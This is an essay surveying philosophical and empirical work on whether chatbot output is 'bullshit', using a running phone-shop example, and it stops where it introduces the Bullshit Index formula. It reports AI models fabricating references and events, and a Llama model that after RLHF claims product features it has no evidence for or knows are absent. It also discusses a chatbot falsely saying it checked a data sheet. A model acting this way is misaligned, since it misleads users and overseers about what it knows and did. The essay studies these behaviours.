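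Empty rhetoric is fluent and appealing but has no substance, as in describing a red car as combining "style, charm, and adventure". Weasel words are vague expressions that avoid a firm statement, as in "Studies suggest our product may help improve results in some cases." Paltering means using true statements to create a false impression, such as citing an investment fund's strong past returns but omitting its high risks. An unverified claim is a confident assertion without evidence or credible support, such as an unsupported statement that a drone delivery system greatly reduces delivery times.

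A reader can often recognise empty rhetoric from the text alone, but the other three usually require further information. Briciu notes that listeners expect speakers with weak evidence to hedge with words like "perhaps" and "reportedly". If several studies really did find a small benefit in some patients, "may help in some cases" would be an accurate summary rather than an evasion. To identify an unverified claim, a reader has to know what evidence there was. Liang and colleagues define paltering as intended to mislead, so identifying it also depends on what the writer knew. A writer who had never heard of the fund's risks could produce the same sentence in good faith. This may partly explain why the people Liang's team asked to label such text agreed only slightly more than chance would predict.

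### The definitions applied to four cases

The definitions are easiest to compare using examples of people whose motives are known. In the first, the phone seller has a blank data sheet and says "Yes" to close the sale. In the second, a graduate student who sincerely tries to be profound writes a fluent passage with no definite meaning. In the third, a student makes up a plausible reference by combining an expert's name with a likely title, without knowing or caring whether the article exists. The article happens to exist and supports the student's point. In the fourth, a financial adviser who knows that a fund is risky tells a cautious saver, accurately, that its past returns have been strong, hoping the saver will think it safe.

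| Case | Frankfurt | Cohen | Stokke and Fallis (2017) | Briciu | Kenyon and Saul | Form of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank data sheet | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unverified claim |
| Passage with no determinate meaning | No | Yes | No | Unclear | No | Empty rhetoric |
| Invented but correct citation | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unverified claim |
| True but misleading sales line | No | No | No | No | No | Paltering |

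The citation gets the same verdicts as the seller's "Yes", even though it was correct. A marker who looked up the article would find nothing wrong and would have to ask how the student came up with it. If the student had been sure no such article existed, she would have been lying, and the 2017 definition would probably no longer count her as a bullshitter.

Only Cohen's definition clearly applies to the obscure passage. Briciu's requires a claim that evidence could support, and a passage with no determinate meaning may not make one. Kenyon and Saul consider the writer's motive, so the same text could be bullshit if an obscure philosopher merely wants to sound deep, but not if he is really trying to reach the truth.

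The sales line is the most awkward case because none of the five definitions counts it as bullshit, while Liang and colleagues treat paltering as one of bullshit's main forms. The adviser carefully chose a true sentence, knowing that it suggests something false. Kenyon and Saul class such speakers with deceptive liars, and Briciu treats a similar case as another kind of misleading speech. Stokke and Fallis's newer test might produce a different result if the adviser would have said the same thing purely for the commission while believing the fund was safe.

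A different adviser, who had never looked at the risks and didn't care about them, could use the same words. This adviser would be bullshitting under all three definitions, inquiry-based, evidence-based and audience-based, by implying that the fund is safe without caring whether it is. So counting the misleading but true statements in a chatbot's answers can show how often its text misleads, but researchers need another measure to tell whether the model is indifferent to the truth.

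## The argument that chatbot text is indifferent to truth

Hicks, Humphries and Slater, three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, argued in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* in June 2024 that the way ChatGPT works shows that it is indifferent to truth. Their examples include a lawyer whose 2023 brief cited court cases that ChatGPT had made up, and a test in which ChatGPT supplied five references for its statements about biology. None of the five titles existed, and the identification numbers belonged to unrelated papers. The philosophers apply their argument to every sentence ChatGPT produces, including the true ones.

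### Soft and hard bullshit

Hicks and colleagues define bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. They call it hard bullshit if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about his aims. A student who bluffs through a seminar produces hard bullshit, because he wants the others to think he has done the reading. Soft bullshit lacks that intention, as when someone talks for the sake of talking and never wonders whether any of it is true.

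Hicks and colleagues have two reasons for wanting the softer category. First, Frankfurt feared that bullshit would erode respect for the distinction between true and false, and talk can do that whether or not the speaker hides anything. Second, some of Frankfurt's own examples seem to involve no deception about the speaker's aims. He discusses Marlboro advertisements suggesting that smokers are as brave as cowboys, and Hicks and colleagues doubt that the advertisers were pretending to believe it.

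Their formal definition of soft bullshit excludes any intention to mislead, but in their introduction they require only a lack of concern for truth. The looser definition fits their argument better, because they conclude that ChatGPT's output is "at minimum" soft bullshit and may be hard bullshit too. That wording would be odd if the output couldn't be both.

The authors admit that the claim about hard bullshit is more controversial, because it depends on whether a program can intend to mislead anyone. They expect the claim about soft bullshit to hold even if ChatGPT has no intentions.

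### The argument in steps

The case for soft bullshit runs as follows:

1. Text produced without concern for its truth is soft bullshit.
2. Developers build ChatGPT to produce likely, human-like text.
3. Nothing in ChatGPT aims at truth.
4. Therefore everything ChatGPT produces is soft bullshit, true sentences included.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that nothing in ChatGPT aims at truth by considering two cases. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it has no intention of conveying truths. If it does have intentions, its design suggests that it aims to produce convincing text rather than accurate text. The paper concludes that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth in both cases.

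If having no intention of conveying truths were enough to make ChatGPT a bullshitter, a rock would be one too, which the authors agree is absurd. They answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces meaningful sentences that look like statements of fact. But this answer doesn't rule out pocket calculators. A calculator that displays 56 after someone enters 7 × 8 has no concern for truth, and its display looks like a statement of fact, yet nobody would call the 56 bullshit. The obvious difference is that engineers designed the calculator to give correct answers. So a program's inability to care about truth isn't enough to support the argument. It also needs the claim that ChatGPT's makers built it for something other than truth, and that nothing they have added since changes this.

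### Likely text and true text

A system that aims to produce likely text can still track the truth as a means to that goal. Suppose a ghostwriter's columns have to pass for a cardiologist's. If cardiologists will read them, he has to get the medicine right, whatever he thinks of medicine. Similarly, a model will predict the next words of an encyclopaedia better if its training has captured the facts the encyclopaedia contains.

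Hicks and colleagues accept part of this. If people are more accurate than chance, true sentences will tend to be more likely than false ones, so ChatGPT may be more accurate than chance too. But they think this makes it no different from a skilled human bullshitter, who includes some truth to be convincing.

*ChatGPT is not bullshit* (Routledge, 2025) argues that it is misleading to call a language model indifferent to truth, and compares the model to a compass. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, but it helps people find geographic north because the field roughly lines up with it. Similarly, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the word that makes the sentence true.

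A system that only predicts text will follow the likely words whether or not they are true, so it is reliable only where the two coincide. They nearly always do for famous plays. For the birthday of a little-known researcher, there is hardly any text to go on, and for a popular misconception, the likeliest continuation may be false.

Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, compares what people can learn from a liar and from a bullshitter. Suppose a friend always understates how much he sleeps because he wants people to think he is an insomniac. If he claims three hours, anyone who knows about the habit can infer that he slept longer. But if he has no idea and picks three because it sounds low, his answer carries no information about how long he slept.

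The friend who made up a number is indifferent to truth in two ways, because he doesn't care about it and his number has no connection with it. When ChatGPT's answer about the capital of Canada depends on facts captured in training, ChatGPT is indifferent only in the first way. Someone who knows how often such answers are right has good reason to believe it. Landes still calls the answer bullshit, because nothing in the model could care whether it is true. Hicks and colleagues need to explain why the missing concern matters more than the connection, and the calculator example suggests that the concern doesn't matter more for machines.

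### Fisher's guardrails

Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, agrees with Hicks and colleagues that chatbots can bullshit but denies that they must. She first questions whether Hicks and colleagues' definition, which relies on indifference to truth, fits a program. Indifference may be a state of mind, which a mindless machine would lack. Even if it only means a lack of concern, a bullshitter has to say something, which normally requires an intention. For example, wind that whistles "shhh" through the trees isn't telling anyone to be quiet.

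She therefore proposes a definition of "mindless bullshitting" that mentions no mental states. A system does this when it answers a request for facts with a statement that could be true or false, without having assessed whether the statement is true. Limiting the definition to requests for facts excludes fiction, since a user who asks for a story doesn't expect reliable information.

Fisher's main example comes from October 2023, when she asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. It produced five paragraphs about a garden party in the summer of 1992, with Major emerging soaked and smiling in front of photographers. A month later, the same prompt produced a reply that no such incident was widely known and that she might be misremembering. She suspected that ChatGPT had begun checking possible answers, though she doesn't base her argument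 on that explanation. New training could have had the same effect without any check at the time of answering.

Developers could add a check at different points. A program could compare a finished draft with online sources before showing it, and remove or flag anything doubtful. Or it could recognise a factual question at the start and send it to another system. For example, Wolfram Alpha, a computation program, can calculate the distance between two cities from their coordinates, and ChatGPT can then include the result in its reply. In retrieval-augmented generation, the program fetches documents relevant to the question and the model draws its answer from them.

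Fisher holds that a chatbot isn't bullshitting when such a process succeeds, even if the answer is false or the sources are poor. Similarly, a person who believes an unreliable newspaper and repeats its claims isn't a bullshitter. Whether a chatbot is bullshitting therefore depends on how developers built the system, and can differ between two of its answers.

Hicks and colleagues had already considered databases and search engines, and they raised two objections. They point out that a chatbot may send the database the wrong query or misread the result. They also argue that the chatbot uses the retrieved text only to make its response more convincing, not to pass on the information. Misreadings don't show indifference, since an honest phone seller can misread a data sheet too. The second objection is harder to assess, but a chatbot that answers from the data sheet will usually change its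 answer when the sheet changes, as an honest seller would, whatever goal one attributes to it.

Fisher's definition is too lenient as worded. It depends only on whether the system assessed the statement, so a chatbot that checked a claim, found it false and produced it anyway would not count as bullshitting. Her explanation of the definition includes a better condition, that available evidence for or against a statement must constrain what the system produces.

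### Training on answers that a program can check

Training, unlike guardrails, can change the model itself, and this creates a problem for Hicks and colleagues' argument for hard bullshit. They compare training to artificial selection, which they say gives a thing a function. On their account, developers honed ChatGPT to imitate human speech, so that is its function. But developers now also train models on sums, software and proofs, and reinforce the answers that pass a check. By the same reasoning, selecting for correct answers should give a model, at least in part, the function of producing them.

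*Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (Routledge, 2025) also rebuts the argument using theories of function. In one of these, from a 1973 paper by the philosopher Larry Wright, a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping explains why animals have hearts. By this standard, the function of a model's ability to solve equations is to give right answers if the ability survived training because its answers were right.

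In mathematics, AI systems now write proofs in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it. When a system presents a theorem only after its proof has passed, the truth constrains its output more tightly than it constrains most human testimony. But the check covers only the theorem as written in code, so someone still has to make sure that the English description matches it.

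Hicks and colleagues anticipated training of this kind in 2024, when they mentioned OpenAI's plan to train models in step-by-step reasoning. They doubted that it would completely solve the problem, and wondered whether the result would still be a language model "rather than some broader form of AI". Limiting the argument to language models without such training would protect it, but it would then no longer cover the chatbots that most people use.

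Much of what models write can't be checked the way Lean checks proofs. Suppose a model tests a new training method, finds a small gain and calls it a major advance in its write-up. That wouldn't prove indifference to truth, because human researchers also overstate results they sincerely believe in. But a record of correct proofs wouldn't guarantee that the model's prose summaries of its own work were accurate.

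Training a model to admit ignorance would help with some of these cases. Wyatt, in *Output first*, imagines a model that has seen only recent medical articles and is asked what year Sally Hemings, a woman enslaved by Thomas Jefferson, was born. If its developers have trained it to answer every question directly, it will make up a year. If they have trained it to answer only when it has relevant information, it should decline. Unlike an indifferent speaker, the second model answers or declines depending on what information it has.

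Made-up answers aren't always a sign of indifference to truth, either. Right-or-wrong grading encourages models to guess, but it also rewards correct answers. A model trained this way is like a quiz contestant who wants to give the correct date and loses nothing by guessing. Everyone knows contestants guess, though, whereas a chatbot's guess usually looks exactly like its other answers.

### Indifference in the reward

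In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) treats that uniform confidence as the central problem and attributes it to the reward in RLHF rather than to next-word prediction. Because raters tend to prefer confident answers, training pushes the model to sound knowledgeable. In one of his examples, a user asks for the time in Tokyo, and a chatbot without access to a clock replies that it is 3:47 p.m. The chatbot says that it can't tell the time only after the user questions its answer.

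DeVilling counts a statement as bullshit when the speaker's confidence depends on the impression it will make rather than on the evidence. This definition concerns how the text is produced, so it doesn't require the speaker to have a state of mind. DeVilling's account also differs from the Glasgow argument on what would fix the problem. If indifference to truth comes from predicting text, every language model has it, but if it comes from the reward, developers could reduce it by rewarding other responses, such as "I don't know" when the model's confidence is low.

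The account best explains the wording of answers. DeVilling says that the signals in RLHF, such as fluency, helpfulness and tone, don't encode truth at all. This is too strong, because raters mark down errors they notice, so the reward follows truth as far as raters can recognise it. The reward also can't explain all fabrication, because a pretrained model already produces false birthdays before RLHF. DeVilling describes his paper as conceptual and reports no new experiments, so it can't show how much indifference RLHF adds, which Liang and colleagues try to measure.

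His most useful point is that good calibration doesn't guarantee honest wording. Suppose a model assigns 70% confidence to its answers on 50 trivia questions and gets 35 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but if every reply reads "The answer is X", users who believe them all will be wrong 15 times without any warning. The estimate of what is true exists inside the model and never reaches the reader. To describe the mismatch, DeVilling proposes a ratio:

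Φ = E[confidence] / E[evidence support]

The numerator is the expected confidence of the wording, which a researcher might judge from hedges and qualifiers. The denominator is the expected strength of the evidence behind it. If both used a scale from 0 to 1, a reply with confidence 0.9 and support 0.3 would score 3, which indicates overclaiming. A hedged reply with 0.3 for both would score 1, as would a confident reply with 0.9 for both. Values well below 1 indicate excessive caution. DeVilling acknowledges that nobody yet has a good way to measure the denominator. For example, text that resembles the training data may repeat a popular error.

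### "Hallucination" or "bullshit"

Hicks and colleagues also object to calling false output "hallucination". In *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, a July 2024 follow-up in Scientific American, they compare ChatGPT with Macbeth, who sees a dagger floating in front of him. Macbeth normally sees what is there, but this time his eyesight fails. They argue that ChatGPT's output is never an attempt to represent the world. The program produces false sentences in the same way as true ones, so "hallucination" wrongly implies a special malfunction. They reject "confabulation" because it similarly suggests that the program fills in a gap only when it gets something wrong.

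"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that calling a chatbot's mistakes "hallucinations" has practical effects. The word suggests that connecting the chatbot to better information would stop the mistakes, a fix the paper predicts will fail. It also encourages people to think of the program as having a mind, and it may shift blame from the people who make and use the program to the program itself.

"Bullshit" has some of the same drawbacks. People usually blame a bullshitter, so calling ChatGPT one can also direct attention away from OpenAI. The authors' alternative, "bullshit machine", avoids this better. According to Wyatt, the philosophers Gunkel and Coghlan object that the comparison with human bullshitters is itself anthropomorphic. A human bullshitter could have cared about the truth and didn't, but whether a language model could care about anything is highly contentious.

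Routledge thinks calling chatbot text "bullshit" wrongly suggests an ulterior motive. An actor rehearsing a script is indifferent to whether the lines are true, but he isn't bullshitting, because he has no further aim that threatens the truth. In *Is ChatGPT Full of Bullshit?*, Gorrieri (2024) had already argued that there is such a motive. She requires that a bullshitter disregard truth, leave this unstated and serve some ulterior purpose, and she thinks ChatGPT meets the last condition because OpenAI built it to keep users in the chat. This makes sense if the company and its product count as one speaker. If they don't, OpenAI has the motive but ChatGPT produces the sentences, and it isn't clear that either meets all three conditions.

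A more practical complaint is that the word "bullshit" ends up applying to everything a chatbot writes. Wyatt contrasts a list of five nonexistent philosophy articles with a chatbot's report on a draft paper, which correctly identifies flaws the paper's author had missed. Hicks and colleagues have to call both bullshit. Wyatt would apply the word only to the list, because he defines bullshit as an assertion that is offered as a contribution to an inquiry but furthers none of the inquiry's aims. This is closer to how an annoyed user would use the word. But it also counts an honest seller's mistaken "Yes" as bullshit, and it excludes the "Yes" of the seller who never looked at the data sheet and happened to be right. Wyatt's definition can pick out useless answers, but it gives up the distinction Frankfurt wanted to draw.

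The authors also wanted the word to change behaviour. Hicks told Times Higher Education in 2024 that he hoped it might dissuade students from using the technology. Routledge thinks the word instead encourages universities to rely on bans and detection tools, which he expects to fail, and distracts from teaching students to question what chatbots produce. He prefers names for particular faults, and suggests "botsplaining" for confident but baseless explanations and "botlicking" for flattery.

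Landes accepts that chatbot text is "bullshit" but doesn't think this should stop people from using chatbots. He imagines a bored visitor to an art museum who says, to sound clever, that the village in the background of Monet's *Haystacks* depicts both stasis and change. His companion studies the paintings and sees that this is right. She has learned something from bullshit because she could check it herself. A programmer can likewise check generated code by running it, and a reader can work through a moral argument. But users can't check a date of birth in these ways if it appears in no record they can reach.

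## Whether a language model can assert, intend or mislead

Suppose a buyer asks a phone shop's chatbot whether a phone supports 5G, and it answers "Yes" although that entry on the data sheet is blank. A human seller who gave that answer just to close the sale would be bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense, but it is harder to say whether the chatbot is. If it has no beliefs or aims, it seems unable to be indifferent to truth in the way a person is, but if it does have them, it may not be indifferent, because its aims may include giving correct answers.

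Having beliefs and aims wouldn't rule out bullshit, since human bullshitters have both. If chatbots have them too, researchers have to find out whether a chatbot's claims follow its beliefs. It is harder to judge whether a chatbot with no beliefs or aims is bullshitting.

### The category-mistake objection

*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a post on a Springer Nature community site, argues that Frankfurt's definition presupposes a speaker who has beliefs and some attitude towards truth. The post claims that ChatGPT has no beliefs, desires or awareness, so "It doesn't care, because it cannot care." On this view, calling ChatGPT indifferent to truth is a category mistake, like calling a function indifferent to its output. Gunkel and Coghlan's complaint about anthropomorphism is a similar objection.

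Ordinary usage supports the objection, since people call something indifferent only if it could have cared. They might call a clerk indifferent to a customer's problem, but not the clerk's desk.

One reply is that critics of chatbots can make their point without attributing an attitude to the chatbot. A working clock's display depends on the time and a stopped clock's does not, though neither clock has attitudes. Similarly, one can ask whether the chatbot would still have answered "Yes" if the data sheet had listed the phone as 4G only. Fisher's definition of mindless bullshitting relies on a similar idea. The category-mistake objection does show that nobody should infer a motive or a character flaw from the answer alone.

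But nobody calls a stopped clock a bullshitter either, plausibly because clocks don't assert anything. On that explanation, the reply works only if chatbots are more like speakers than clocks are.

### What assertion requires

To assert something is to put it forward as true and become answerable for it. Someone who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone speaks a meaningful sentence but doesn't assert it. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) compare chatbots with the main philosophical accounts of what else assertion requires.

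Liars assert things they don't believe, so the requirement in some early accounts that a speaker believe the claim is too strong. A weaker requirement is that the speaker be able to believe or disbelieve the claim. The philosopher Bernard Williams wrote in 1973 that assertion involves "deciding to say something which does or does not mirror what you believe", and he concluded that a machine could assert only in an impoverished sense.

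There is some evidence that models have states resembling beliefs. Williams and Bayne cite a 2024 study by Marks and Tegmark, who found that a pattern of internal activity in two of Meta's Llama models tracked whether a statement was true. When they altered this activity, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. So the pattern both carried information about truth and affected what the models did with a statement, as a belief would. Whether that is enough for belief is disputed, and Williams and Bayne claim only that such states are "somewhat belief-like".

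Other accounts focus on intention. In 1957 Paul Grice proposed that a speaker who means something intends the hearer to believe it, to recognise that intention, and to believe it partly because of that recognition. This requires a speaker who can reason about other minds, an ability that Williams and Bayne describe as brittle at best in the models of 2024, though newer models may do better. Grice's account may also demand too much of people, since someone who remarks on the weather at a bus stop hardly seems to form three nested intentions. Some evidence suggests that models have simpler goal-like states. Todd and colleagues found internal states that represent a task, such as translating English into Spanish, and could start or stop the task by changing them.

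Many philosophers instead define assertion by a rule. Depending on the version, people should assert only what they know, what they believe, what they have good reason to believe, or what is true. The chatbot's "Yes" breaks the rules about knowledge and good reasons, and it also breaks the rule about truth if the phone lacks 5G. But a parrot that squawks "Yes" at the same moment breaks no rule, because the rules don't apply to parrots. Philosophers who define assertion this way therefore have to explain what makes the rules apply to a speaker. If a speaker needs only an implicit grasp of the rules, they may apply to chatbots, because chatbots' answers mostly follow them.

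Marsili's *The definition of assertion* describes an influential view on which asserting something involves a commitment to its truth. A seller who makes this commitment by answering "Yes" to a buyer's question should be ready to give a reason, shouldn't say "No" a minute later, and should take the claim back if the manufacturer contradicts it. Advanced chatbots do these things fairly well within a conversation. But if the buyer comes back the next day, the chatbot may have no record of its answer, and it would face no penalty for giving the opposite one. So although it behaves like a committed speaker, it isn't clear that it is answerable to anyone.

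### Sanctions and borderline assertion

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) treat answerability as the central issue. They hold that an entity can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and the people it deals with can sanction it. A model that has only been pretrained doesn't meet the first requirement, because its outputs function only as probable continuations of a text. Further training for correctness may give them that descriptive function, but they argue that such a model still can't be sanctioned.

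Butlin and Viebahn hold that sanctioning a speaker takes more than complaining. Listeners must keep track of how credible the speaker is, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. People do keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and RLHF makes models sensitive to human judgments of their answers. But a chatbot loses nothing that matters to it when people stop trusting it. Butlin and Viebahn compare it with a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings and recalibrates itself after enough presses. The presses change the thermometer's readings, but it seems odd to call them sanctions. They suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about something, for a loss of credibility to be bad for it.

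Williams and Bayne accept much of this but think it shows that chatbots are borderline cases. They compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today. Her answer is something like her older brother's statement that he went to the zoo, but she may only partly understand the word and know little about the rules for making claims. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion. They think chatbots belong in the same broad category, though with a different mix of abilities. The self-calibrating thermometer doesn't, because it can't explain a reading, defend it, or switch between reporting facts and telling a story.

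Green and Michel argue that asserting, like promising and betting, is an all-or-nothing act. This is hard to accept because children don't seem to start asserting things on a particular day. But the idea of proto-assertion is less helpful for deciding who is answerable for a claim. Nobody holds a toddler responsible for saying "zoo!", and her parents didn't make the claim for her. A more capable chatbot would come closer to a human speaker in understanding, reasoning about other minds and explaining its answers, but it could still fail Butlin and Viebahn's standard because it had nothing to lose.

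### The company as the speaker

Another possibility is that a chatbot's words should be attributed to someone else. In 2023, Bergstrom and Ogbunu attributed the intent behind ChatGPT's bullshit to its designers. A Language Log post titled *ChatGPT is bullshit*, about Hicks, Humphries and Slater's paper of the same name, likewise suggests calling such output "Frankfurtian bullshit by proxy".

The idea of proxy speech is older than ChatGPT. In 2013, the philosopher Philip Nickel described a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to a shop for flour. She speaks to the shopkeeper, but the father is making the request and is responsible for it. By analogy, the phone shop speaks through its chatbot. The analogy fits well because the phone shop chose to put the chatbot on its website to answer customers on its behalf.

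The theory that a chatbot speaks as a proxy for its company fits ChatGPT less well. When ChatGPT described John Major falling into a pond, nobody at OpenAI had a claim about Major to pass on. Butlin and Viebahn raise a different problem, which Williams and Bayne endorse. Some proxies only read out a script, whereas a chatbot composes sentences that nobody at the company has seen. Other proxies, such as press officers, have to judge what the company would want to say. They make assertions about the company's views and can be blamed for getting them wrong. If chatbots are proxies of this kind, they need the abilities that the theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

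A defender could reply that people can commit themselves to words they haven't seen. Someone who signs a blank cheque may owe whatever amount another person writes on it. Similarly, a shop that invites customers to rely on its chatbot could be committed to the "Yes" without knowing about it. This seems right about commitment, but no one at the shop intended this buyer to believe that this phone has 5G.

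### A character in a game of make-believe

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) keeps the traditional requirements for meaningful speech and concludes that chatbot text is literally meaningless. He thinks people can still use it sensibly by treating it as a prop in a game of make-believe. If an actor playing Brutus stabbed Caesar with a banana, the audience would imagine a dagger, regardless of what the banana farmer intended. Similarly, the shapes in chatbot text resemble words closely enough for the user to imagine a character speaking.

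Mallory's main example is ELIZA, an early program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build it, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum saw this as evidence of delusional thinking. Mallory suggests that she was no more deluded than a theatregoer who cries when a character dies, and she may just have wanted privacy while typing about personal matters. Mallory's best argument is that if users weren't pretending, millions of them would have to believe sincerely that a person-like speaker was answering their questions, which is implausible.

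Make-believe can also teach people about the real world. Someone told that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot learns where the town is by imagining Italy as a boot. Mallory thinks people get real answers from calculators and chatbots in the same way, and that how much to trust an answer depends on how the system works.

Williams and Bayne object that this view makes chatbots different from calculators only in being more convincing props, when chatbots seem to have more of the abilities that speech requires. The shop example raises another difficulty. The buyer may be pretending that there is an assistant behind the chat window, but he really believes that the phone has 5G, and he pays for it. Mallory's theory can describe this, because it allows people to take claims from the game and believe them outside it, but the buyer still ends up with a false belief. Mallory accepts that the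 theory doesn't cover people who are fooled about the speaker, such as someone who argues with a bot on Twitter thinking it is human.

### Effective belief and effective intent

Liang and colleagues treat AI systems as agents that can bullshit "in Frankfurt's full sense". They define a model's effective belief as how it represents reality internally and its effective intent as the outcome it prioritises, without trying to establish that it has conscious beliefs or desires. For example, a shopping assistant might represent a feature as unlikely to exist but tell users the product has it because they like that answer. Its effective belief is that the feature is probably missing, and its effective intent is to please users.

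One of their experiments closely resembles the phone shop. An assistant helped a user choose among three products. The researchers privately told the assistant that the cheapest one had the feature the user wanted, told it that the product lacked the feature, or left this unspecified. Another language model then classified what the assistant had claimed. The table gives the share of replies that claimed the feature was present, before and after RLHF trained Llama-3-8b, a small open model, for immediate user satisfaction.

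| Information the assistant had | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The middle row corresponds to the blank data sheet. When the information was missing, the model usually didn't answer "Yes" before this training, but usually did afterwards. The architecture hadn't changed, so next-word prediction alone can't explain the difference. The model's claims still depended somewhat on the information, since it claimed absent features less often than present ones. When it claimed a feature that its information showed to be absent, "lying" might be the better word, if the model can lie at all.

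The functional view has the advantage that researchers can test it, but one can object that optimising a system for an outcome doesn't give it an intention. Many hoverflies have yellow and black stripes because birds mistake them for wasps. The stripes function to mislead birds, but the hoverflies don't intend to mislead them. RLHF might similarly give a model a habit of answering "Yes" without giving it any plan to deceive.

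People also infer human intentions from behaviour, as a defender could point out, but the best evidence of an intention is usually that someone changes methods when circumstances change. If a seller hides his commission from buyers, admits it to an inspector and invents a new story when a buyer finds the payslip, he clearly intends to conceal it from buyers. Similar behaviour by an assistant would be much stronger evidence of an intention than answering "Yes" too often. Either a flexible plan or a fixed habit could produce the percentages in this experiment.

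### Whether chatbots produce hard bullshit

In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, hard bullshit involves an attempt to mislead people about the speaker's aims. So the buyer would have to be misled about the nature of the answer, not just wrong about 5G. For instance, he might take it as a report of what the shop knows when it is really whatever reply tends to please customers. The views differ on who, if anyone, is trying to give him that impression.

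| View | Who asserts that the phone has 5G | Whether the "Yes" is hard bullshit | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category mistake | Nobody | No, though the shop may mislead the buyer about what the chatbot does | The people who built or installed the chatbot |
| Assertion requires sanctions | Nobody, unless the shop speaks through the chatbot | Not on the chatbot's part | A person or company that others can sanction |
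| Borderline assertion | The chatbot, in part | At most a borderline case | Left open, but the chatbot can't bear it all |
| Company as speaker | The shop | Yes, if the shop means to hide that nobody checks the answers | The shop |
| Make-believe | A fictional sales assistant | Only within the fiction | Left open, since a fictional assistant can't refund anyone |
| Functional view | The chatbot | Yes, if its effective intent includes hiding that it aims to please | Left open, though the developer chose the reward |

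Whether the shop owner is misleading buyers depends largely on what she knows. Suppose she has noticed that the chatbot answers "Yes" when the data sheet is blank, but she advertises it as an expert adviser and instructs it never to admit ignorance. She is then misleading buyers about the kind of answer they are getting, and using the chatbot to produce hard bullshit. An owner who installed the same chatbot believing that it checked the data sheet isn't doing this. She may still be careless about evidence, which is enough for bullshit on Briciu's definition but not on Frankfurt's.

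Whether the developer intends to mislead is less clear. A company that trains a model on user satisfaction may foresee that the model will sound better informed than it is, but foreseeing this isn't the same as intending it. The company may also warn users that the model makes mistakes. The ulterior motive Gorrieri describes, keeping users in the chat, would explain why a company tolerates the effect but wouldn't prove that it set out to deceive anyone.

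The best candidate for hard bullshit by the chatbot itself would be a false description of its own procedure. If it answers "Yes, I've just checked the data sheet" when it has checked nothing, it misrepresents both how it reached its answer and what it knows about the phone. On the functional view, this would be hard bullshit if training had favoured such descriptions because they made people trust the answers. Someone who requires conscious intention would still call it a malfunction or bad design. The case for hard bullshit by chatbots therefore remains weaker than the case for soft bullshit.

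### Who is responsible for the answer

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. By this standard, the buyer has no good reason to believe the "Yes" unless the shop or someone else accepts responsibility for it. That seems too strict if the buyer has tested the chatbot on hundreds of phones and found it right nearly every time, because he then has evidence of his own, as Landes would point out. But few buyers have such evidence, and most rely on the shop's reputation.

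*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that treating chatbots as proxies leaves a gap in responsibility, because a speaker owes something, such as a reason or a retraction, to the particular person addressed. Responsibility then seems to belong to the chatbot itself. The paper concludes that either chatbots don't really speak or people need a broader idea of responsibility that could include chatbots. The gap looks smaller in the phone shop's case, because its staff can apologise, correct the answer and refund the buyer. It is harder to find a person who owes the user an explanation for the answers of a general chatbot that anyone can ask about anything.

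Courts have begun to deal with such cases without deciding whether chatbots can assert. On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany ruled against a cosmetic surgery clinic whose website chatbot had described its two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title they didn't hold. The court ordered the clinic to stop, but the judgment was not yet final when Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026) reported it in June. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) notes that the court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party, and that the ruling is consistent with a 2024 Canadian decision.

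Another German ruling extends this approach beyond a company's statements about itself. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that the court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, rejected the defence that users can check for themselves, and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". This resembles the blank cheque, because Google is answerable for sentences that no employee wrote or approved. However, liability doesn't prove authorship, since people can be liable for things they didn't do themselves, as a dog's owner may be for a bite.

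The missing intention may matter more in English law. Young's *When chatbots mislead* (2026) says that traditional principles of misrepresentation depend on human intention and agency, which autonomous systems put in question. New Law Journal's *Chatbots in the dock as AI liability questions mount* (2026) adds that AI systems are not legal persons, so claimants have to sue developers, operators or the companies that deploy the systems. A buyer in England who relied on the chatbot's "Yes" would therefore have to connect that answer to the shop or the developer, even if nobody at either company knew the chatbot had given it.

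## Measuring whether a model's claims follow its own estimate of the truth

Whether a phone shop chatbot's "Yes" is bullshit depends on how the chatbot arrived at it, though a court can hold the shop liable for the answer without asking about that. Researchers measure the probability a model gives to a statement being true, compare this estimate with what the model claims, and repeat the comparison over many statements. If the claims follow the estimates, the model isn't indifferent to truth in any sense an experiment can detect, even if many of its estimates are wrong. This test doesn't settle whether the estimates count as real beliefs.

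### The Bullshit Index

Liang and colleagues combine the two measurements in the Bullshit Index (BI), a score from 0 to 1:

BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ × √(q(1 − q))

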